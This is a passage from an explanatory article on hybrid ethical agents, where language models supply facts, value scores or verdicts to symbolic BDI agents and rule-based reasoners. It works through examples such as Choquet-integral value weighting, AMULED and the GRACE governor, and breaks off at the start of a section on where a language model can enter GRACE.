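# Language models as ethical judgment components inside symbolic agent architectures

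## What does each part of the hybrid agent do, and why combine them?

A hybrid ethical agent is a computer program that makes an ethical decision in two steps. In the recognition step, a language model (a neural network trained on text) takes a description of a situation and returns words, labels or scores, such as a label that someone may come to harm or a score of 0.6 for how much an action promotes security. In the decision step, a symbolic program applies explicit rules and priorities to that output and picks an action.

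Each part is meant to make up for what the other lacks. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, place methods for building morality into machines on a continuum, with the popular ones at its ends. At one end, programmers write the moral rules by hand. At the other, a model learns its behaviour from data, without any explicit moral principles. People can read and verify hand-written rules, but Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that such rules have to capture the full moral complexity of a setting before the agent starts work, which is hardly realistic for a general-purpose system. Learned behaviour extends to cases that no programmer foresaw, but nobody can read off the reasons behind it.

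### How a BDI agent works

The symbolic half is often a BDI agent, a program that chooses its plans from explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. In software, the three terms refer only to stored data. A belief, for example, can be a variable, a database entry or a logical formula.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use an air-traffic system to argue that an agent needs separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. No single sensor reading covers the whole wind field, so the system needs a running record of the likely state of the world, which forms its beliefs. It also needs a record of its objectives, or desires, which may clash (land one flight at 19:00, another at 19:01, and get the most out of the runway). The wind can shift while the system is still calculating, or while an aircraft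 is flying the course it was given. Recomputing the best course at every moment takes too long, but a system that never recomputes will follow plans that have stopped working. The system therefore stores the course it has committed to, its intention, and reconsiders only when something significant changes.

de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures* (2020), break the resulting cycle into four steps: collect events, update beliefs, select plans, execute. Take a robot that helps an elderly person at home. At nine o'clock a timer fires and the program puts an event in its queue. It updates its beliefs: medication is due. Then it searches its plan library, where each entry has a trigger, a context condition and a body. One entry might run: when medication is due, and if the patient is awake, fetch the pills, bring them over and give a reminder. The trigger matches, the stored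 beliefs satisfy the condition, and the program adopts the plan as an intention. It executes one step, fetching the pills, and the cycle starts again. If a step is itself a goal, such as getting to the kitchen, the program finds a plan for that too and stacks it on top. If the patient says no, the refusal comes in as a new event on a later pass.

Nothing described so far involves ethics. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues point out in *No Pizza for You* (2017) that when two plans both fit, the programmer has often already decided which one the agent will choose, through their order in a file or a built-in criterion such as speed. An ethical agent needs a better basis for that choice, and researchers have used values, norms and reasons to provide one.

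### Values, norms and reasons

A normative reasoner is a program that derives what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted from stated facts and explicit rules. It can sit inside a BDI agent or beside another kind of program. Jahn and colleagues use the example of a therapy chatbot, which has to keep confidences but recognise when it must break them. A patient might, for example, tell it in confidence about a plan for self-harm.

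Values are things worth promoting, such as privacy and safety, and an action can promote or demote them. Norms are rules that state an obligation, prohibition or permission, such as "do not pass on what a patient says" and "if a life is at risk, alert the emergency contact". A reasoner given only the facts and these two norms would derive that alerting the contact is both forbidden and obligatory. Giving the norm about risk to life a higher priority removes the contradiction, and the program must then raise the alert.

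A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action and that other facts can outweigh. The patient spoke in confidence, which is a reason not to alert anyone, but the danger is serious, which is a reason to do so. The danger may outweigh the confidentiality, but the confidentiality still matters and may affect how much of the conversation to pass on.

Jahn and colleagues build on reasons because they find values too underspecified to compute with and abstract principles too rigid. The complaint about values has some support. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles and found that authors often use the word without defining it. Those who define it roughly agree on "abstract principles that guide behaviour", and several borrow psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values, which includes security, power, benevolence and tradition.

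Still, values are useful for comparing options that nobody wrote a rule about, which a set of norms handles badly. For example, the value of health favours salad over pizza, and walking to the shop over driving there.

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* (2016), describe a BDI agent that trades shares and keeps its ethical knowledge in three separate layers. The first links actions to values. For example, trading shares in a nuclear power producer goes against promoting renewable energy but supports fighting climate change. The second holds moral rules, which give actions or values ratings such as moral or immoral. The third holds ethical principles for choosing an action when the ratings, the agent's goals and the feasible actions conflict. A user who disagrees with one layer can edit it without changing the others.

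### Ethical agents before language models

Cranefield and colleagues' agent orders meals for an elderly person. A programmer has annotated its plans with their effects on four values: the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. The effects add up along each course of action. (The figures for the local pizzeria average over good weather, when walking there is an option, and bad weather, when it is not.)

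| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 7,674 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 9,126 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 10,331 |
| Chain pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 10,550 |

Each value *v* has a target *T(v)* and a current level *S(v)*. The program looks for the meal that minimises

Σ sal(v) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

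where sal(v), the salience, is a weight for how much the value matters to the goal at hand. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones. The penalties in the table assume that every value starts 50 points below target and that every salience is 1. The frozen meal then leaves shortfalls of 40, 40, 57 and 35, whose squares sum to 7,674, the lowest total. Cranefield and colleagues likewise report the frozen meal as the best choice when all four values are equally important, and toast when wealth overrides everything else.

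An ethical governor is a module that vets or selects another program's actions on ethical grounds. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (Cardoso et al., 2022) presents a general-purpose version in which each ethical concern has its own BDI agent. These agents suggest actions, and a separate arbiter agent chooses among them. In one simulation, a robot tries to keep a person away from radioactive cells without crowding them. Suppose the person is near a highly radioactive cell, the robot is some distance away, and the person is still annoyed by its earlier hovering. The safety agent suggests moving closer and the autonomy agent suggests staying put, each with utility 3. The arbiter multiplies safety scores by 1.2, so it chooses moving closer, which scores 3.6 against 3 for staying put. A person chose the 1.2 weight, and anyone can find it in the code and dispute it.

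The value-driven agent weighs duties using a principle that a program learned from ethicists' verdicts on example cases, rather than a ranking written by hand. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) describe a version for eldercare in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) had already implemented the design in both a simulated and a real robot, as reported in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*. The agent starts from ten yes/no perceptions, such as "battery low" or "refused medication". A decision tree uses these to score how much each of six possible actions would satisfy or violate each of seven duties, from +2 to −2. The principle then compares the actions in pairs, using ten clauses that each list minimum differences between duty scores.

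When a patient refuses medicine after a reminder, the robot warns the patient that it will notify an overseer, rather than notifying the overseer straight away or looking for other tasks. Warning and notifying score the same on six duties, including minimising harm, where both do some good, and doing the patient good, where both fall short. On respect for autonomy, warning scores −1 and notifying −2. Warning therefore beats notifying under a clause favouring actions that are no worse on any duty, with a little slack for keeping the robot ready for work. Warning also narrowly beats looking for other tasks. It scores 2 points better on minimising harm and 2 points worse on doing good, which is the largest loss the relevant clause allows.

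### Where the labels came from

These agents can justify their choices down to the number, but people supplied the numbers and facts behind those choices. A programmer decided that eating toast reduces health by 10 points. In the radiation simulation, a person counts as annoyed once the robot has been next to them for at least four steps in a row. Cointe and colleagues gave their traders beliefs about which companies produce nuclear energy and which hold a forestry label. For the eldercare robot, the project's ethicist supplied the examples from which the decision tree learned its duty scores. That robot has ten yes/no perceptions, which allow at most 1,024 combinations, and it can't register anything a patient says that fits none of the ten.

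*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that the case studies it surveyed either gathered evidence by very simple means or used an "oracle", an outside source that delivered the information in the right form. The design of the earliest system, a governor for autonomous weapons, rested on the explicit assumption that accurate target discrimination was possible. Another system, ETHAN, chose among flight plans for unmanned aircraft. Its developers used a program called a model checker to verify that it would break an ethical principle only if every other option was worse. This strong guarantee depends on accurate labels, because each plan arrived already labelled with the principles it would break.

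Older rule-based systems in general had the same problem, which Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) call the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. People have to enter the knowledge largely by hand, and the system can't answer questions outside its rules. The rules may also need revising, because an encoding of a user's values that suits one context may not suit the next. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues address this problem in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. Because of these limits, ethical agents stayed in small, prepared domains.

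### What a language model can take over

A language model accepts any description as input, so it looks like the missing oracle, but designers give it very different tasks. Suppose the eldercare patient answers the reminder with "Not now, those make me drowsy and my sister is coming."

| Job for the language model | Possible output | What is left to the symbolic program |
|---|---|---|
| Extract plain facts | No dose taken; patient reports drowsiness; visitor expected | All of the evaluation and the choice |
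| Apply evaluative labels | Harm is foreseeable; waiting promotes autonomy, 0.8 | Weighing the labels, choosing |
| Decide which features matter | The drowsiness matters, the visit does not | Weighing whatever got through, choosing |
| Propose options | Offer the dose again after the visit | Accepting, ranking or rejecting the options |
| Judge outright | The robot should leave the patient alone | At most a veto |

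Of these jobs, only judging outright takes the decision away from the symbolic part. Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, did this job. Jahn and colleagues note that it predicted people's verdicts with high accuracy but with systematic biases. The other four jobs leave the final choice to explicit rules, but they differ greatly in how much moral work remains for those rules. If the model supplies only plain facts, the symbolic program still has to establish that a missed dose amounts to harm, for instance through a counts-as rule, which classifies a plain fact under a normative category. A model that returns "harm is foreseeable", or that scores values, as in some newer agents, has already taken that step. If the model drops the drowsiness as irrelevant, no priority ordering will bring it back, and the rules cannot select an option they were never given.

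The table also assumes a symbolic program exists. A developer can prompt a language model to write its answer under the headings "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions", and the output will look much like the record of a BDI agent. In a real BDI interpreter, beliefs and plans sit in data structures outside the model. If the belief that the patient is awake is deleted, a plan with that context condition cannot start. In the prompted version, the beliefs and intentions are just generated text, and nothing prevents the next action from contradicting them. Bădică and colleagues similarly note that a fact in a prompt affects the current session but does not revise what the model has stored in its weights.

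Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, worry that agent builders are abandoning the BDI structure because the models perform so well without it. Following earlier authors, they call this trend eliminativism. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes the division of work a hybrid needs, in which generative models may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding program has to adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules.

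Dividing the work this way may keep an agent's ethical reasoning open to inspection, or it may instead move the opaque part of the judgment into the recognition step, before any explicit rule applies.

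## How does an agent decide when a language model scores the values at stake?

A programmer scored the options by hand for Cranefield and colleagues' meal-ordering agent. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez (2025), in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*, use a text classifier instead. Their agent receives each option as a short description in ordinary language. The classifier, built on a small language-processing network called BERT, scores how far the description promotes or demotes each of 19 values. A formula combines the scores with weights for each value's importance to the agent, and the agent picks the option with the highest result.

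This system ranks options by value, which a BDI agent needs to do when several plans fit. It is not itself a BDI agent, since it has no plan library and commits to no intentions.

### Schwartz's values and the classifier

The 19 values are an expansion of Schwartz's original ten, which form a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle divides into four wedges:

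| Wedge | Values | Opposite wedge |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues refined the list to 19, mostly by splitting values, such as security into personal and societal security. They also added humility and "face", which is concern for one's public image.

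BERT is already trained on general text. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez added a classification layer and trained it on text fragments that people had labelled with the values each one promotes or demotes. The English version of this collection has about 74,000 sentences from news and political manifestos, according to Yeste and Rosso's *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026). For each new description, the classifier returns 19 numbers, positive for promotion and negative for demotion. An earlier agent by Marcelo Karanik and colleagues used a similar decision formula, but someone had to supply the numbers, which covered only promotion.

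The classifier measures how strongly a text is associated with a value, but the design treats this as the extent to which the action promotes the value. The two can differ: an advertisement for a burglar alarm will be strongly associated with security whether or not the alarm works.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) distinguish a value's grounding from an agent's value system. The grounding is what the value means in a particular setting, such as which routes count as safe. The value system is how much weight the agent gives each value relative to the others. In Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez's agent, the classifier supplies the grounding, and explicit weights written into the agent form the value system.

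### How the weights combine

The weights form a fuzzy measure, which assigns a number to each value and to every set of values. The empty set weighs 0, the full set weighs 1, and adding a value to a set can never lower its weight. No other rules constrain the weights, so a pair of values can weigh more or less than its two members added together. Engineers also use fuzzy measures to trade off design criteria for machines, as in *A Fuzzy-based Framework to Support Multicriteria Design of Mechatronic Systems* (2020).

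Before normalising, the weight of a set *A* is

w(A) = Σ w(v) + Σ ic(v, u) × w(v) × w(u)

The first sum runs over the values in the set and the second over every pair of them. The interaction coefficient, ic, depends on where the pair sits on Schwartz's circle:

- −0.25 if both values are in the same wedge
- 0 if they are in adjacent wedges
- +0.25 if they are in opposite wedges

An agent that cares about achievement probably cares about power too, so counting both in full would partly count the same motive twice. Few agents care about both power and universalism, so the formula gives a bonus to an option that serves both. Hedonism, face and humility each belong to two wedges. They get −0.25 when paired with values in either of those wedges and +0.25 when paired with values in the other two.

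Moving from ten values to 19 puts more values in each wedge, which can break the rule that adding a value never lowers a set's weight. If every value in a set shares a wedge with a new value *v*, adding *v* changes the set's weight by w(v) × (1 − 0.25 × W), where W is the sum of the individual weights of the values already in the set. This change is negative when W exceeds 4. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez therefore require the weights of the parts of any one original value to sum to at most 1.

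Take an agent with only two values, achievement with a weight of 0.5 and power with 0.4. They share a wedge, so the pair weighs

0.5 + 0.4 − 0.25 × (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.85

The program divides each weight by the weight of the full set, here 0.85. Achievement then has a weight of about 0.59, power about 0.47, and the pair 1.

### From scores to a choice

An ordinary weighted average has no use for the weights of sets. The Choquet integral does. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest, x₁ to xₙ, sets x₀ to 0, and computes

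C = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) × w(Aᵢ)

where Aᵢ contains the values ranked from i upwards, all of which score at least xᵢ. In other words, each slice of score counts in proportion to the combined weight of all the values that reach it.

Suppose one option is to apply for a manager's job, and the classifier scores the description at 0.8 for achievement and 0.3 for power. Both values reach 0.3, so the first 0.3 counts at the pair's full weight of 1. Only achievement covers the remaining 0.5, which counts at 0.59. The agent's alignment with the option is therefore

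0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.59 ≈ 0.59

Now suppose someone rewords the description and the classifier scores power at 0.6. The alignment rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.72. If another option has an alignment of 0.65, the agent would have chosen that option before the rewording but now chooses the manager's job. The choice changes because the classifier's score changed, even though the job and the agent's values stayed the same.

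The reading also matters more here than the interaction coefficient. In the table, the weights stay at 0.5 and 0.4, but the second value falls in different wedges.

| Second value's wedge | Weight of the pair | Alignment if second value scores 0.3 | Alignment if it scores 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Adjacent | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Opposite | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Moving the second value to the opposite side of the circle changes the alignment by at most 0.03, while doubling its score changes the alignment by at least 0.12.

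The program handles demotions with a signed Choquet integral, which subtracts the Choquet integral over the demoted values from the one over the promoted values. Suppose a different job promotes achievement by 0.8 but demotes power by 0.3. The positive part is 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.47, the negative part is 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.14, and the alignment is 0.33. If the classifier misses the demotion and gives power a 0, the alignment rises to 0.47. The agent can take the option with the highest alignment or accept every option whose alignment is positive.

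### A simulated election

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez tested the agent on a choice between the UK's Labour and Conservative parties. The classifier scored two texts, each a summary of one party's ideology. For the agents' weights, they drew on Schwartz's findings about which values go with voting centre-left, and assumed the reverse for centre-right voters. The two model voters came out as expected:

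| | Alignment with Labour | Alignment with Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voter | 0.0727 | 0.0265 |
| Right-wing voter | 0.0636 | 0.0924 |

They then created 100 variants of each voter by randomly adjusting the weights. A weight of 0.5, for example, could move by up to 0.15. In 98% of cases the variant voted like the original. In a final run they gave 250 agents random weights that followed the order of Schwartz's circle. Agents that leaned towards self-transcendence tended to vote Labour, and those that leaned towards self-enhancement tended to vote Conservative.

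These results show that the decision step is coherent and stable. Similar weights produce similar votes, and the votes fit what psychologists know about values and politics. The design partly guarantees this fit, because the weights of the two model voters came from research on how people with those values vote. No real voter took part, so the test can't show whether the agent would predict or match anyone's actual choice.

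The simulation tests the recognition step much less. Hundreds of simulated voters used the same two sets of scores, and the experiment varied the weights but not the scores. A matching test of the recognition step would reword the party summaries and count how many votes changed. Party summaries are also easy for a classifier trained on manifestos to score. A patient's reasons for refusing medicine would be much further from its training data.

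Even so, errors in the recognition step affected votes. The classifier found values that the Conservative text demotes but none that the Labour text demotes. Nothing was subtracted from Labour's score, so no agent could have a negative alignment with Labour, however right-wing its weights. The right-wing voter's alignment with Labour is nearly as high as the left-wing voter's. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez report that agents without a strong ideology were predisposed to vote Labour as a result. They had suggested that automatic scoring could eliminate the bias of a human annotator, but the classifier's output was also biased.

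### Larger models as value scorers

The formula does not depend on BERT, so a larger language model could supply the scores. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (De la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski, 2026), from the same centre in Madrid, describes a system that could do this. One language model turns academic papers on a theory of values into a structured list of definitions and examples, which experts can edit. A second model detects which values a text expresses, and a third grades how strongly the text supports or resists each one and gives a short justification.

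One example describes a person who used to want to climb the corporate ladder but now cares more about fulfilment than titles. The models label the text as strongly supporting self-direction and mildly resisting achievement. They justify the second label by noting that the text presents ambition as a former goal. BERT outputs only a number, with no explanation, but a model's written justification may not reflect how it produced the label.

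De la Cruz and colleagues describe linking this system to a decision model as ongoing work. The link would require choices that look technical but affect the outcome. The Choquet integral takes numbers as input, so someone has to decide whether "mild resistance" is −0.2 or −0.5. The scale also includes "reframing", a grade for texts that shift a value's meaning without supporting or opposing it, and this grade has no obvious place between −1 and +1.

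*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes a simpler approach and prompts a language model to rate a text on all 19 Schwartz values from 1 to 6. The prompt tells the model to ignore mere mentions of a value's name and rate only what the text recommends, which guards against high ratings for texts that mention security without promoting it. But the lowest rating means only that the text does not reflect the value at all, so the scale cannot show that a text demotes a value. An agent that used these ratings directly would repeat the Labour problem for every option.

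### A value scorer tested against people's choices

In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a similar design with human decisions. They had GPT-4 write household scenarios with possible actions and score each action from −1 to +1 on six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. After a four-person team reviewed the results, a smaller network learned to produce such scores. An explicit formula then adjusts the scores for the user's stated priorities and compares the actions in pairs, value by value. It ranks each action by how strongly it beats the others on average, minus how strongly they beat it.

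In a small study, 40 people rated how much the six values mattered to them and then ranked actions in 11 scenarios. The program's first choice matched the person's 46.1% of the time. GPT-5, the best of the seven language models tested, matched 38.0% of the time, although it received the same ratings and two other people's answers as examples. Without the ratings as explicit weights, the program's figure fell to 31.8%, so they accounted for much of its success.

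Because the formula is written out, anyone can work through it and find its quirks, which nobody could do with the network that produces the initial scores. One step rewards an action when the size of its score matches how much the user cares about the value, whether the score is positive or negative. An action that violates security as badly as possible starts at −1. After this step, its score is about −0.40 for a user who gives security top priority and −0.70 for a user who doesn't care about security at all, which looks backwards. A later step multiplies each comparison by the user's priority, which shrinks the second user's figure to almost nothing, so the final ranking largely hides the effect. The adjustment seems to help, since the similarity between the program's rankings and people's fell from 73.2% to 68.9% without it.

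### Merging verdicts instead of weighing values

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, also combine a language model with an explicit formula, but their model rates the actions themselves. Their system, AMULED, uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent first learns its main task. GPT-4o-mini then rates the available actions from the standpoint of five moral theories:

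- consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes
- deontology, which judges them by duties and rules
- virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting
- care ethics, which stresses relationships and empathy
- social justice, which stresses fairness and equality

For each of the five theories, the model gives each action a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. A formula merges the five sets of probabilities into a reward for retraining the agent. A penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour helps the agent stay good at its main task.

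The merging formula comes from sensor fusion, where engineers combine measurements from several instruments. It gives less weight to a theory whose ratings conflict with the others, and adjusts for how much information each set of ratings carries. It then applies Dempster's rule, which in the simplest case multiplies the probabilities for each action and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose one theory gives "go up" 0.6 and "go right" 0.4, while another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The products are 0.42 and 0.12, which rescale to 0.78 and 0.22, so the merged rating favors "go up" more strongly than either original rating did.

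This makes more sense for thermometers than for moral theories, because a thermometer that disagrees with all the others is probably broken, while a theory may be right even if it is the only one that condemns an action. Dempster's rule also assumes that its sources are independent, but here a single language model produces all five sets of ratings. An error in the model's interpretation of the situation may therefore affect all five, and merging them will then increase confidence in that error.

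In one of the two test tasks, GPT-4o-mini made mistakes of this kind. A robot crosses a grid to fetch milk. It should pass through the squares of crying babies, which soothes them, and avoid those of sleeping babies. The model sometimes noted that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that moving there went against its moral goals, but still moved right because the milk was in that direction. Moving up would also have brought the robot closer to the milk, without waking anyone. In a hybrid agent, the label "sleeping baby to the right" and a rule against waking babies would have been enough to exclude the move.

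AMULED nevertheless learned to handle the babies almost perfectly, though an agent with a hand-written reward did better. In the other task, a car had to avoid collisions while rescuing grandmothers trapped in traffic. AMULED rescued more of them than an agent trained on simulated human feedback. The agent with a hand-written reward rescued the most, but it also had many more collisions and lane changes. Dubey and colleagues have not yet compared AMULED's choices with people's moral judgments.

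AMULED's merging formula is as explicit as the Choquet integral, but it combines ratings of actions rather than scores for individual values. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez's agent records that the manager's job scores 0.8 for achievement and 0.3 for power, along with a weight for each value. A critic can argue that power deserves less weight, or that the 0.3 is wrong, then change the number and recompute the choice. AMULED's record might show that "go up" was rated 0.7 under care ethics. The model also writes out its reasons, but the formula doesn't use them, and the sleeping-baby case shows that the model's choice can contradict them. A critic could therefore reduce the influence of care ethics, but could not correct one mistaken fact or value judgment and recompute the choice. The merged ratings are also used only to train the agent, which then chooses its moves with a neural network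 rather than an explicit formula.

A system can also have explicit weights for its values without explicitly weighing those values against each other. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, a household agent in which a language model receives numerical weights for seven values and proposes a series of subgoals, such as tidying a room. Further prompts have a model criticise and improve the series. A symbolic planner then works out the physical steps for each subgoal or reports that no plan can reach it. The planner can't check whether the agent should have done something else first, such as resting.

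A language model scored the agents' behaviour and gave ValuePlanner a total value of 17.1, against 11.9 for the next-best system. But ValuePlanner's behaviour reflected its assigned priorities no better than ReAct's did. ReAct is a much simpler agent that reasons one step at a time. The rank correlation between behaviour and priorities was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.81 for ReAct, where 1 is a perfect match.

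### Value scores in a BDI agent

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have evaluated a BDI agent that chooses between its plans using value scores from a language model. The parts of such an agent do exist separately. Machine learning is common in BDI planning, where Agiollo and Omicini count 62 works that use it to generate, select or optimise plans, and Cranefield and colleagues' agent already selects plans by value.

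A developer could attach a description to each plan and have a language model score the descriptions in advance, so that people could check every score before the agent ran. But the same plan can promote different values in different circumstances. Reminding a patient to take a pill promotes health at 9 a.m., but at 3 a.m. it may only disturb their sleep. De la Cruz and colleagues object to fixed scores in general for this reason. The developer could instead have the model score the plans again, using a description of the current situation, whenever more than one plan fits, but the agent would then act on scores that nobody has reviewed.

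A further problem is that an agent cannot meaningfully add a classifier's scores across the steps of a plan. A score of 0.3 for security is not an amount of security, and if the agent added such scores, a plan described in six steps could score higher than the same plan described in three. Cranefield and colleagues' agent can add up the effects of each step because a programmer put them all on a common scale.

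## How does an agent decide when a language model supplies facts to a rule-based reasoner?

Value scores need a common scale, and a language model's output doesn't have one. An agent can avoid this problem by asking the model for facts instead, such as whether a patient has stated a wish or whether someone is likely to get hurt. Each fact is either true or false, and explicit rules determine what follows from it. The agent then needs a way to decide when its rules conflict.

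### Default rules and priorities

The philosopher John Horty developed a decision method that treats reasons as default rules. A default rule, such as "if a patient expresses a wish, follow it", holds unless a higher-priority rule defeats it. Dargasz (2025) explains in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* that the rule's premise is the reason and its conclusion is the action that the reason favours.

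A theory of this kind has a set of facts, a set of default rules and a priority order over the rules. To find out what an agent ought to do, a program looks for rules that it can accept together. Relative to the facts and the rules accepted so far, a rule is

- triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the accepted rules' conclusions
- conflicted if those facts and conclusions rule out its own conclusion
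- defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion incompatible with its own

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A set of rules is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding once the program accepts that set. The agent acts on the conclusions of a stable set.

Suppose a patient asks a therapy chatbot to send their new address to their sister. The facts trigger two rules, one that favours protecting sensitive data and a higher-priority one that favours following the patient's wishes. Accepting only the privacy rule is unstable, because the wish rule defeats it. The program can stably accept only the wish rule, because nothing defeats that rule, so the chatbot should share the address. The privacy rule stays in the theory and applies again the next time sensitive data comes up.

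Without the priority, both sets would be stable and would recommend incompatible actions. Horty describes two ways to read such a result. Either the agent has two obligations and can't meet both, or it has a single obligation to take one action or the other.

Dargasz also distinguishes fixed from variable priorities. Under a fixed order, wishes outrank privacy in every situation. Under a variable order, further reasons set the ranking, so a theory could put privacy first when the patient is confused. A variable order is more flexible, but the agent must also recognise when the patient is confused.

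### How GRACE uses default rules

Jahn and colleagues build their architecture, GRACE (short for Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment), around a reasoner of this type. It wraps around an existing AI agent without changing the agent itself, and runs three modules in sequence:

- The Moral Module takes in an observation, such as a patient's message, and derives which types of action are permitted.
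- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which picks a concrete action of a permitted type.
- The Guard checks that action and blocks it if it doesn't fit.

A Moral Advisor, who may be a user, an overseer or an expert committee, can object to what the agent did and explain why.

The Moral Module works with types of action because moral reasons rarely concern individual steps. For example, there are reasons to respect privacy but none to generate one particular string of words. Jahn and colleagues borrow the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder. In GRACE, each type is meant to be a logical formula that is true or false of a whole course of action. The module can send its reasons along with the permitted types, so that the agent doesn't have to work out by trial and error why the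 Guard keeps blocking it.

The general rules contain blanks, as in the privacy rule "if X is sensitive data, protect X". When a message arrives, the module checks whether the observation supports any of the rules' premises. If the patient has mentioned an address, the module fills in the blank and gets "protect the address". Rules whose premises have no match do not affect the decision.

The filled-in rules inherit the fixed priorities of the general ones, but two versions of the same rule aren't ranked against each other. So if a patient asks the chatbot to phone their sister and also not to involve the family, the theory can't rank the two wishes.

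### The therapy example

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with the privacy rule and the wish rule and ranks the wish rule higher. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module infers that the patient's location is sensitive data and finds no explicit wish, so the only permitted type of action is to protect the location.

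This prevents the assistant from sending anyone to the park, so the assistant does nothing. The Guard confirms that doing nothing discloses no location and allows it. All three modules worked as designed, but the theory had no rule about harm, so the most important fact in the message had no effect.

The adviser now sends a correction stating what the assistant did (nothing), what it should have done (report the risk) and why (harm was foreseeable). The Moral Module compares the correction with the types of action it had permitted. Reporting wasn't among them, so the fault lies in its own rules and not in the other two modules. It adds a new rule, "if harm X is foreseeable, report X", and ranks it above every rule that the case had triggered, which here was only the privacy rule. The patient had expressed no wish, so the new rule remains unranked against the rule about patients' wishes.

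In the next message, the patient again plans to go to the park and hurt themselves, but also asks the assistant not to intervene. This triggers all three rules:

| Rule | Fact from the message | Favoured action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The location is sensitive | Protect the location | Defeated by the harm rule |
| Wish | The patient wants no intervention | Don't intervene | Permitted |
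| Harm | Self-harm is foreseeable | Report the risk | Permitted |

The agent can protect the location if it doesn't intervene, but an effective report must tell the emergency services where to go. The harm rule outranks the privacy rule, so reporting takes precedence over protecting the location. Reporting also conflicts with the patient's wish, but neither the harm rule nor the wish rule has priority over the other. Each of these two rules forms a stable set on its own, so the module permits either reporting or not intervening.

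The Decision-Making Module, a language model in this example, then makes the choice. Jahn and colleagues suppose that it decides to call for help because this best fits its goal of providing therapy. It could also estimate how likely the patient is to go through with the plan and whether an intervention would succeed. The Guard then checks the call and might reject it if the number isn't an emergency number.

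So the neural module makes the hardest moral choice in the example. GRACE is supposed to keep moral reasoning apart from the pursuit of the agent's goals, yet here the therapeutic goal determines whether the assistant tries to prevent self-harm or respects a refusal. A record of the explicit reasoning would contain the three facts, the defeated privacy rule and the two permitted types, but not the grounds for calling. If the language model had decided to leave the patient alone, the Guard would have allowed that too.

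### What a correction can and cannot fix

An adviser could close this gap with a correction in favour of reporting. Jahn and colleagues don't take the example further, but their updating rule would then rank harm above wishes, because this time the case triggered the wish rule. From then on, the module would permit only reporting in such cases.

The new ranking would be very broad, however. If a patient intended to keep smoking and asked the assistant not to tell anyone, the assistant would have to report it, because some harm is foreseeable. If an adviser objected, the theory would have to rank the patient's wishes above harm, and a strict priority order can't contain both rankings. Variable priorities would help, as would narrower rules, such as one that applies only to grave and imminent harm. With either solution, whatever reads the messages would have to draw finer distinctions. Jahn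 and colleagues note that the quality of the theory depends on the quality of the feedback.

GRACE's method of deriving and checking permissions also has two odd consequences. The harm rule defeats the privacy rule even if the assistant then decides not to report anything. The permitted types also don't include protecting the location, although the assistant could easily do that while respecting the patient's wish.

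The other concerns the Guard, which by definition passes an action if it fits *some* permitted type. Suppose a patient mentions their address and asks not to discuss their family. The module permits "protect the address" and "don't discuss the family", which are compatible. Under a literal reading of the definition, the Guard would pass a reply about the family as long as it kept the address private. The module could avoid this by combining the conclusions of each stable set into a single requirement.

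### Where a language model can enter

GRACE has three places for a language model, and Jahn and colleagues specify them to different degrees:

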